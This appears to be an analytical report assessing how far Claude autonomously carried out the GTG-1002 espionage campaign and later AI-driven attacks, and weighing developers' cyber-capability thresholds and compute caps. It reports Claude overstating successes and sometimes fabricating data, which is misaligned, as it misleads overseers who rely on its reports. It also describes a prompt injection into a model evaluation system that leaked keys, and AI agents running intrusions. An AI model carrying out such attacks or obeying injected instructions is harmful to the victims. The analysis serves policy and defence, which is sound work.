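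The group targeted roughly 50 organisations in several countries, but Anthropic says the operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China and used automated workflows for scouting elsewhere. The confirmed victims include an education company, from which the group took students' personal data, and a retailer, whose production systems it breached. Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. That is hard to reconcile with hands-on work only in China, unless an automated workflow obtained the records or the agency had left them exposed.

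Unlike the 2025 campaign, GTG-10007 searched for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. An agent loaded the internal software of a network device into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code. It looked for likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried the code on a copy of the product in the group's own laboratory. If the exploit failed, the agent changed it and tried again, and this workflow could run while its owners were away.

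One such workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Separate research on a major security product yielded several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its laboratory. Anthropic does not say whether the products' makers have also confirmed them. It saw the group try to exploit the same types of network device at government organisations around the world, but does not say that the group used the new flaws to get into any of them. The students' involvement is striking because two years earlier this might have looked like the work of a well-funded agency, but Anthropic does not say how much of the research they did themselves.

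### Criminals and a lone activist

Three other cases in the 2026 report have no apparent link to a state. The largest involves several operators whom Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work.

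GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, shifted its attacks from hotel booking and financial platforms to the AI industry. It broke into one AI vendor by planting malicious instructions in a system the vendor used to evaluate models, which caused the system to reveal its keys. The group used the same method against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried and failed to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released.

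The third case, GTG-50029, involved a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them. The Chinese group, GTG-1002, got inside only a handful of its about 30 targets, but those were major companies and government agencies, which are probably harder to enter than political websites. Claude helped the activist write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

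All three operations used stolen keys to AI services for at least part of their work. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers, who also paid for it. With stolen keys, attackers can keep using a model after its developer has banned their own accounts.

Anthropic concludes that the operating model it documented in November 2025 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. This is partly because attackers no longer have to build their own scaffold. Anyone can download a public framework such as PentAGI, which automates much of an attack, and several of the 2026 operations used public frameworks or software derived from them.

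The cases support this claim as Anthropic words it, since they include at least one example from each class. They provide little evidence about how common such operations are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and says they are not typical misuse. Not all of them resembled the 2025 campaign. In some, Claude only helped to write malware or phishing kits, and Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

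### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's actions to techniques in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the ratings are added, an account can score fairly high without any known victim.

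The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the attackers' behaviour, and the techniques did shift somewhat. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9 per cent more frequent and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more frequent, while building tools such as malware became 12 per cent less frequent. But they acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting serious intruders, the average banned account would look more dangerous even if the attackers had not changed.

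Guru and colleagues also picked these accounts out of a larger number because they had enough detail to classify, and accounts that did more may well have left more detail. A selected sample of banned accounts cannot by itself establish their conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They treat each account as one actor, although GTG-1002 alone used many accounts. Verizon, the telecommunications company, included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but the data and the scoring are Anthropic's.

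GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but that does not explain its score, because several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way the group had Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. They also say that ATT&CK has no category for this, so their count of techniques does not measure the quality that supposedly makes the campaign exceptional.

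Most of the 832 accounts Anthropic had caught used Claude to prepare attacks, and about two thirds used it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a network, as Claude did for GTG-1002. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample. The study stops in March 2026, before some of the operations in the September report, so the share may have risen since.

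## How much of the attack did the AI carry out by itself?

Even if Anthropic's records are accurate, they do not establish how much of the attack Claude carried out by itself. The figure usually given is 80 to 90 per cent, but Anthropic has never defined what this is a percentage of.

Anthropic's November report credits Claude with 80 to 90 per cent of "tactical work" and the operators with 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". The ranges add up to 100 per cent as if they were shares of the same thing, but tactical work is only part of the total effort. The report describes the operators only as choosing targets and giving approvals, which is not tactical work, so it leaves 10 to 20 per cent of the tactical work unexplained. Either the operators also did some of the hacking by hand, or Claude's percentage is a share of all the work in the attacks.

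Graham's written testimony fits the broader meaning better. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's "tasks", and that people did the remaining tasks, which were reviewing Claude's output and directing the models. He did not explain what counts as one task.

### Time, steps and approvals

Anthropic's two timed examples show how much the AI's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. Claude spent 1 to 4 hours on the break-in, while a human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. On the database theft, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

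For the break-in, the operator's share of the combined time ranges from 0.8 per cent (two minutes out of 242), if the shortest review goes with Claude's longest run, to 14 per cent (ten minutes out of 70), if the longest review goes with the shortest run. For the database theft, the range is 1.4 to 14 per cent. These extremes are unlikely, because a longer job probably takes longer to review. If the shortest review goes with the shortest run and the longest review with the longest run, the operator's share is only 3 to 5 per cent.

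That is well below the 10 to 20 per cent Anthropic attributes to people. To reach that range, an operator would have had to spend 27 to 60 minutes on a break-in that took Claude four hours. The examples may have gone unusually smoothly, Anthropic may have included human work outside the timed reviews, or its percentages may not measure time at all.

Counting steps comes closer to the published range. For the break-in, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation. For the database theft it lists nine and two. Claude's share is then 88 and 82 per cent, both inside the range. This may well be a coincidence, because Anthropic does not say that it counted actions. The result also depends on how finely one divides the work. Anthropic groups Claude's 14 break-in actions under five headings, and counting those headings reduces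 its share to five of seven, or 71 per cent. Counting every command Claude issued would probably raise it above 99 per cent.

| What one counts | Claude's share, break-in | Claude's share, database theft |
|---|---|---|
| Time, all possible pairings | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Time, short with short and long with long | 96–97% | 95–96% |
| Actions Anthropic lists | 88% | 82% |
| Approvals | 0% | 0% |

### The decisions people kept

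The last row is the main reason to interpret the others with caution. People approved every exploitation, the final choice of data to take, and at least the more sensitive uses of stolen credentials. An operator can take five minutes to stop an attack that Claude has spent hours preparing, so the operator's share of the time understates their control.

Anthropic estimates on its summary page that people made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If "campaign" means the attack on a single target, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions had all 30 attacks run to the end. The real number was presumably much lower, since most attempts failed. People may also have intervened in smaller ways that Anthropic did not count, since the estimate covers only "critical" decisions.

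In The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave examples of the operators' replies to Claude: "Yes, continue", "Don't continue", and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Unlike the first two, the third takes a person who knows what a plausible result would be.

Klein told the *Journal* that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", with minimal human interaction after that. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which also draws on an interview with him, puts more emphasis on the human role. In it, he described Claude listing the systems it had found at a target, then waiting for a person to review the list before testing them. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's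 diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back to work.

*AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) compares the operators to managers. Claude did the "hands on keyboard" work, while people decided which risks to accept and which intelligence to collect first. The comparison seems fair, but some managers approve every request they get. Anthropic has not published how often the operators refused permission or changed Claude's plan, which would show how much their approvals mattered.

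It is also unclear whether the approvals reflect a limit of the model or a preference of the operators. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator at these points. Guru and colleagues report that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of a victim's records, but a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. They differ slightly from Graham in taking this as a sign that the operator had kept the consequential decisions and delegated the rest.

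A spy agency might well want to approve a break-in at a foreign government even if its best human hacker were carrying it out. If the operators made Claude wait for approval for that sort of reason, a more reckless group could skip the approvals, and the model could have done more alone than it did in this campaign. If they made it wait because they could not trust its results, skipping the approvals would have made the attacks less effective.

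### False results and the work of checking them

There was reason to distrust what Claude reported. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told the *Journal* that Claude might report getting into an internal system when it had not, and that this exaggeration "required the human review".

Anthropic gives no error rate, and its descriptions of how often Claude erred vary. In the November report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data. Graham told the committee that the models frequently hallucinated, or made things up. On the summary page, written for general readers, Anthropic mentions only occasional false claims.

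Software could catch some of these errors. The scaffold included a service that listened for callbacks, which are signals that a target's system sends back if an exploit has run. Claude used callbacks to test its exploit in the break-in example. But a callback can't show whether a stolen document is secret or already public, so the group needed a person or another source of information to check that.

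Graham's figure for the human share includes this checking, because he assigned the review of Claude's outputs to the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. But Anthropic probably missed some of it, since it sees only what people do with Claude. Its records would not show an operator trying a password in another window, or opening a stolen file to see whether it was worth anything. If the operator in the longest version of the break-in did 30 minutes of such unrecorded checking, the human time would rise from ten minutes to 40, and the human share from 4 to 14 per cent.

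False results also complicate Claude's side of the calculation, because an hour it spent collecting worthless data looks much like an hour of successful theft when measured by requests and activity. Most of the effort probably went into targets the group never breached, since the *Journal* reports at most four successful intrusions. Human hackers often fail too, so this does not make the percentage wrong, but the percentage covers all attempted work, including failures. Claude's share of the work that succeeded could be higher or lower.

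### The work people did in advance

Klein told CyberScoop that building the group's scaffold was the hardest part of the system and the "human intensive" part. The scaffold handled scripting and server setup, and it made sure Claude followed each step correctly. People also had to connect Claude to the hacking tools. A percentage based on activity during the attacks doesn't count any of this preparatory work.

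The omission matters less the more often the group reused the scaffold. Anthropic has not estimated how long the scaffold took to build. If it took 320 hours, an invented figure equal to two people working for a month, that would be almost 11 hours per target across 30 targets. When this is added to the timed examples, people would account for roughly half to four fifths of the total time per target, instead of 3 to 5 per cent. Across 3,000 targets, the building time would be only about six minutes each, and the human share would be 6 or 7 per cent.

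An estimate of how many people the group needed on an ordinary day can reasonably leave out the time spent building the framework. That time matters more in judging whether an unskilled person could have done the same with Claude alone. On Klein's account, an unskilled person probably couldn't have done so in September 2025. Later groups could skip much of the building work by downloading a public framework.

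A more basic objection is that much of the apparent autonomy came from the scaffold, which kept the whole attack moving, while a single instance of Claude may have done only a small job and stopped. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, similarly calls the operation a "hybrid model", closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. She finds the 90 per cent figure hard to accept because linking complex phases without human validation remains difficult.

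Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, replied in the same article that critics were focusing on the wrong thing. He thought the attacks were trivial and that the new element was the orchestration, which the AI had largely driven itself. Uren also thinks the innovation is the framework, and that the campaign looks more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. But people wrote the framework, so Wilkes's reply partly supports the objection.

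The best evidence of how much Claude did by itself is its response to systems that the scaffold's developers had probably not planned for. In one network, according to Guru and colleagues, it found a system for signing software packages and a set of accounts used by programs rather than people, and it adapted its approach to both. It took private keys from internal machines and access tokens from the victim's cloud services, then used them to reach other systems. It also decided what to probe next without waiting for the operator. An ordinary script can do such things only where its programmer has foreseen the situation. If the description is right, the scaffold supplied the memory and the order of the phases, while Claude made many of the choices within each phase. However, the description was written by three Anthropic employees, and outsiders have not seen the logs.

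### Why would attackers get better results than everyone else?

The security researcher Dan Tentler doubted Anthropic's account because the attackers seemed to get results from the model that other users cannot. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cites researchers who had found that the agents of 2025 could not perform multi-step tasks without human input. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that Anthropic's claims were plausible but likely overstated.

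The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. The group failed against most of its targets and had to deal with the same invented answers that other users get. Ajao thought those details made the account more believable.

Attackers can also tolerate more failure than most customers. Uren points out that an agent that sometimes makes mistakes is still worth using for hackers who have many possible victims and don't mind losing one. An engineer who needs a particular program to work has less room for error. The group also had a scaffold that ordinary users lack and a way around Claude's refusals.

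The attackers were not the only people getting such results. CyberScoop cites the start-up XBOW, whose AI tool for finding software flaws topped the leaderboards at companies such as HackerOne, which arrange payments to outsiders who report such flaws. Finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion, but New York University's ransomware experiment covered more of the steps. Anthropic's 2026 cases go further, if its account of them is accurate. In most of the cyber operations in its September report, Anthropic found that AI directly executed or orchestrated attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In the Russian group's phishing work, the operators intervened mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the automated workflows.

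Anthropic did not claim that Claude worked reliably, which makes Tentler's objection much weaker. But the objection is still a good reason to ask about Claude's failures as well as its successes. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but complained that nobody outside the company knew where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to intervene.

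### What the request rate can prove

At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for an operator to type or approve each one. But this rate combines many instances, so it doesn't show that any one of them worked alone for long. Thirty instances each making one request every ten seconds would make three a second, and each might only be doing a short job that the scaffold had just assigned. At that rate, 3,000 requests would take about 17 minutes, so the peak could have been brief. A better measure would be how many actions Claude took between human messages. Anthropic presumably has those numbers but has not published them.

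The timed examples come closest to showing how long Claude worked without a person. The break-in is listed as taking one to four hours, but the operator reviewed the work partway through, so Claude's longest stretch alone was shorter than that. In the database theft, the only review came after all nine of Claude's steps. Claude may therefore have logged in, searched the database, copied it and sorted the contents over two to six hours with nobody intervening.

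The evidence supports calling the attack "autonomous" only in a limited sense. Once a person had chosen the target and allowed the attack to proceed, Claude could decide on and carry out a long series of steps within a stage. The evidence does not show an AI running a whole intrusion without people, and Klein himself called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is about right.

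The premise that the AI did most of the work is therefore reasonable if "work" means carrying out the steps of the attacks and Anthropic's records are sound. But the group needed an operator who could recognise a false result, and people skilled enough to build the scaffold.

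## Did the AI add an ability that counts as dangerous?

A model can make attackers more dangerous by giving them a new ability, such as breaking into a kind of system they never could before. It can also let them do familiar things with far less labour, so that they attack more often or need fewer people. Most sceptics of Anthropic's report argued that the attackers did nothing new. Anthropic largely agrees, but argues that the campaign is serious because of the labour Claude saved.

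### Known techniques and ordinary tools

Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Other researchers compared AI agents to Metasploit, a toolkit that has supplied hackers with ready-made exploits since 2003. Metasploit made attacks easier but gave skilled hackers few new abilities, and the sceptics saw Claude in much the same way.

Anthropic's own account suggests that the campaign's techniques were not new. Anthropic wrote that the group's programming work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had applied existing methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. These statements are good evidence because a company that wants its model to look impressive has little reason to concede this if it could claim otherwise. The results were also modest, since most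 of the roughly 30 attempts failed.

The concession is narrower than it may seem, because a hacker can use an old technique to find a flaw that nobody has reported. In Anthropic's break-in example, Claude exploited a server-side request forgery flaw. This type of flaw is well known, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone already knew about that particular one. Clearer reports of attackers using AI to find unknown flaws came in 2026 and involved the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007.

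Attackers can also do plenty of damage with known flaws, because organisations are slow to fix them. Michael Coates, a venture investor who once led security at Mozilla, gave the House Committee on Homeland Security figures from Verizon's 2025 data breach report. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and the median fix took 32 days. For flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, the median time to mass exploitation was five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, so they can't be subtracted directly, but they suggest that attackers often have weeks to exploit a published flaw.

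The comparison with Metasploit also leaves out the person who has to choose an exploit, read the result and decide what to try next. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos, who thought the attackers had used existing tools but put an AI agent in place of the human who would normally operate them. He concluded that defenders face nothing new but have much less time to spot an attack. Hackers had Metasploit for two decades and still needed human operators, so an agent that replaces them saves labour that Metasploit did not.

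### One operator and a team of ten

The main evidence for how much labour Claude saved is Graham's estimate, which he called preliminary, that it did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein similarly told CyberScoop that the work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks". Anthropic has not explained how it reached either figure.

An estimate like this could easily be too high. Claude listed hundreds of services, kept notes on everything and spent some of its time on findings that turned out to be false. A human team would probably have skipped much of that work and gone for the targets that looked promising. Repeating everything Claude did would therefore take more people than stealing the same files. The estimate also seems to leave out the people who built the scaffold. But ten people have to coordinate and can't all work through the night, so a real team might have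 needed more than ten to keep the same pace.

The saving in staff also matters more to someone working alone than to a Chinese state agency, which can presumably find ten more hackers. Anthropic wrote that less experienced and less resourced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks, and Coates similarly argued that AI is removing the limits of skill and money that used to hold back lone hackers. But Graham described GTG-1002 as sophisticated and well resourced, so the campaign is evidence that a strong group could manage with fewer people. Concluding that a weak group could become strong takes a further step, for which the activist who got inside at least 14 political organisations in 2026 is better evidence.

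Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, acknowledged in CyberScoop that tools like Claude give attackers speed and scale. She asked whether that was enough for attackers to choose a language model, despite its false results, over other kinds of automation. The answer depends partly on how many of the model's attempts succeed.

### How a low success rate can pay

GTG-1002 got into only a handful of 30 targets, but each attempt may have taken very little human labour. Suppose a team of ten people without AI attacks 30 targets in a month and gets into 12 (40 per cent), while one operator with Claude attacks 30 similar targets in a month and gets into four (about 13 per cent). The *Wall Street Journal* reported up to four successful intrusions for GTG-1002, and the ten-to-one staffing ratio is Anthropic's estimate. The month, the human team's success rate and the two person-months allowed for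 building the scaffold are invented.

| | Labour in person-months | Break-ins | Break-ins per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people without AI, one month | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| One operator with Claude, one month | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| One operator with Claude, one month, plus building the scaffold | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| One operator with Claude, 12 months, plus building the scaffold | 14 | 48 | 3.4 |

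The operator fails far more often than the team but gets more than three times as many break-ins per month of work. In general, using the AI saves labour per break-in if it reduces the labour per attempt by a larger factor than it reduces the success rate. Here each attempt takes a tenth of the human labour, so Claude breaks even at a success rate of 4 per cent, a tenth of the human rate, or just over one target in 30.

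The result depends heavily on the ten-person estimate. If one operator with Claude replaced only three people, and those three could have broken into 12 targets in the month, both methods would yield four break-ins per person-month and Claude would give no advantage. Building the scaffold also cancels nearly all the gain in the first month. The 12-month row assumes that nobody interrupts the operator for a year, but Anthropic began banning GTG-1002's accounts within weeks.

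In the example, every break-in is also equally valuable. That is roughly right for a criminal who will rob anyone, but a spy agency may want one particular ministry. With the labour the human team needs for one attempt, the agency could use Claude to try the ministry ten times. Those attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stops the first will probably stop the next, and each failure gives the ministry another chance to notice. If they were independent, the agency's chance of getting in at least once would be 1 − (26/30)^10, or about 76 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the team's single attempt. If every attempt had the same outcome, the chance would stay at 13 per cent, the same as for one attempt with Claude.

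### The missing comparison

None of this shows how much Claude improved GTG-1002's abilities. Measuring that would require knowing how the same group would have done without Claude, given the same targets and the same amount of time. Anthropic has published no such comparison, and it could hardly have run one with a foreign espionage group.

The attackers' earlier record might provide a rough baseline. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. If the overlap points to a particular older group, that group's record before it used Claude would show roughly how many targets it normally broke into and how long it took. Without a baseline, the low success rate is hard to interpret, because a handful out of 30 could be better or worse than the group's usual result.

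The comparison would also have to assume that the group had its ordinary software. Jen Easterly complained that outsiders "still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have done. If a script could have handled half of the tasks, Claude contributed at most the other half, even if it carried out all of them.

Coates told the House Committee on Homeland Security about an experiment that comes closer to a measurement. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had an autonomous AI agent and human professionals look for flaws in a live network. By Coates's account, the agent outperformed nine of the ten human participants at a fraction of the cost, and 82 per cent of its discoveries were valid. This makes it more believable that an agent could replace several skilled people. But the experiment didn't measure uplift, which is how much more people can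 do with an agent than without one. Security testers also work with the owner's permission and have less need than a spy to stay hidden.

The evidence that the AI added a new ability is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it saved a lot of labour, but this depends on an estimate that one company gave without explanation.

### How developers define dangerous hacking ability

AI developers take extra precautions when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, so they have had to decide for themselves when that happens. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, defines two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

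| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal |
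| What OpenAI's rules require | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, plus security controls | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| When OpenAI first applied it | 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution | 1 September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model reached that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model had passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs, so the company could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The security company Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex described the High label as a conservative way of releasing a model.

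On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the definition, partly because the model had built working exploits for previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser. OpenAI judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

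Anthropic's November report does not rate Claude's hacking ability on any comparable scale. It also does not name the model, so a rating of a particular Claude model from mid-2025 might not apply to the campaign. Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security describes fast progress across models but does not place any of them above or below a danger line. In his team's tests, models could do few basic hacking tasks in 2023, did them reliably in 2024, and by 2025 had begun to beat humans in some head-to-head competitions.

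The closest available comparison is OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published in the same month as Anthropic's report. It describes a coding model that was "very capable" in cybersecurity but did not reach the High level. This suggests that Claude would also have been below High in September 2025, but the evidence is weak because the two companies' models may have differed a lot in cybersecurity ability.

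### Would the campaign have met OpenAI's definition?

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that each of the severely harmful cyber incidents it studied required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. Anthropic found little advanced exploit development in the GTG-1002 campaign. People approved the move from scouting to exploitation, and Claude frequently claimed successes it had not had. Inconsistency was probably Claude's clearest weakness, and OpenAI gave the same reason for rating GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

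Other wording from OpenAI supports counting the campaign as High. The framework's definition begins with removing bottlenecks to scaling, and a shortage of skilled staff is such a bottleneck. If Claude really replaced ten people, it removed a good part of that shortage. OpenAI also wrote in a December 2025 post that High covers models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. A model can assist with an intrusion without automating all of it, so Claude comes much closer to meeting this description. Whether the campaign counts as High therefore depends on which of OpenAI's descriptions one applies.

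The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the definition of the High threshold vague and objected that the definition requires "automating", when AI might massively boost human hackers before it can replace them. GTG-1002 looks like an example of this. The operators stayed in charge and corrected Claude's mistakes, and by Anthropic's estimate they still got through about ten times as much work. The definitions may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

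### Does harm below a threshold show that it is too high?

If Claude was below OpenAI's High threshold and still helped spies steal from several companies and government agencies, that would not by itself show that the threshold is too high. OpenAI designed its levels around what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It says it chose a high bar deliberately and that its other safety measures also deal with lesser harms. A few successful intrusions, however serious for the victims, are the sort of harm one would expect from models below that threshold.

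By reducing the labour each attack takes, AI might let a smaller organisation do severe harm through many attacks, even if no single attack is new. If each break-in cost its victim $10 million (an invented figure), it would take 20,000 of them to do $200 billion of damage. At the rates in the example above, and ignoring the work of building the scaffold, about 420 operators with Claude could carry out that many in a year, compared with about 1,400 hackers without it. This assumes that there are enough similar victims and that their defences don't improve. A dollar figure is also a poor measure of espionage.

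Under its framework, OpenAI decides which abilities to track partly by whether a harm is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. This test includes the scale of the harm, the type of attacker and the cost, so a familiar attack can count as new if it becomes much cheaper. The harm could therefore be net new even if Beaumont is right that the attackers invented nothing. For GTG-1002, probably only the cost has changed, because a state agency could presumably have put ten hackers on 30 targets in 2021. For a lone activist, the ability to mount such a campaign may itself be new.

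The harm alone is therefore a poor reason to lower the threshold. A better reason would be evidence that models rated below High already remove the bottleneck that High is supposed to describe. Even then, the tests might be at fault rather than the threshold. OpenAI's most realistic test, Cyber Range, measures whether a model can carry out a whole operation in an imitation network. OpenAI admits that this network lacks the active defences and clutter of a real one, which makes the test too easy. But the test is also harder than real misuse in one way, because the model must complete the operation itself, whereas GTG-1002 had an operator to catch false results. A model could fail the test and still be very useful to a skilled attacker. Comparing how people perform with and without the model would detect this, but lowering the pass mark might not.

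A developer that sets its threshold for High too low has to add safeguards to more models, which costs money and annoys some legitimate users. If a cap were set too low, those models would be forbidden altogether.

The commentary on OpenAI's framework considered cyber misuse a fairly low-stakes problem for models that customers reach through a developer's servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. The GTG-1002 case supports the claim about early detection, since Anthropic caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. But Anthropic banned accounts instead of withdrawing Claude, and attackers in 2026 used stolen keys to get around such bans. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer may not see the misuse and cannot withdraw the model.

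## Which proposed caps would have allowed the model that was used?

Anthropic has not disclosed which Claude model GTG-1002 used or how much computation went into training it. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign names Claude Code but not the model. Outsiders therefore have to compare each cap with estimates for every model the group could have used. The estimates are rough, but some caps are so far below all of them that they would clearly have ruled out whichever model was used.

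### The candidates

The newest model the attackers could have used is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1*, about a month before the first attacks. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had come out in May, and customers could still use several older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late, on 29 September according to Epoch AI, about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign.

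The estimates below come from a list that Epoch AI keeps of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No estimate | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Comparison with other models | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models | 50 |
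| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Anthropic's remarks on cost | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 16 |

Willison (2025) quotes a message from Anthropic to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. According to the message, 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but future models would be much bigger. Epoch's range for 3.7 Sonnet is wide because the same money buys different amounts of computation depending on the chips and the price.

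Epoch estimated the training compute of 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus from their test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute was known. It then read off from each curve the compute that matched the Claude model's score, and took the median. When Epoch tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of about five. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

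The Claude 4 figures are even less reliable, and Epoch labels them speculative. It supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up 3.5 Sonnet and that Opus 4, being larger, took more compute to train. Opus 4.1 has no figure, but its name suggests that it is Opus 4 with some further training. It also scores only slightly higher than Opus 4 on Epoch's index of general capability (145 against 143), so its training compute is probably similar.

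Anthropic also sold smaller models called Haiku, none of which appears on Epoch's list. Even if the group used one of them for some tasks, a cap's effect on the campaign would have depended mainly on whether it allowed the most capable model the campaign needed.

These errors hardly matter for a cap at 10^24 FLOP. Sonnet 4 would fit under that cap only if Epoch's figure were 50 times too high, and 3.5 Sonnet would still be at about 7 × 10^24 if its figure were five times too high. A cap at 10^25 would probably rule out the model too, though an older Sonnet might just fit. At 10^26, the answer depends on which model the group used. The Sonnet models would probably fit, but Opus 4 might not, because Epoch's range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

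Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how frontier models behave in general, although it can observe only its own models. If so, it matters less which Claude model was used, because Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is in the same range.

### MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI, a run of that size costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect fairly small companies as well as large ones.

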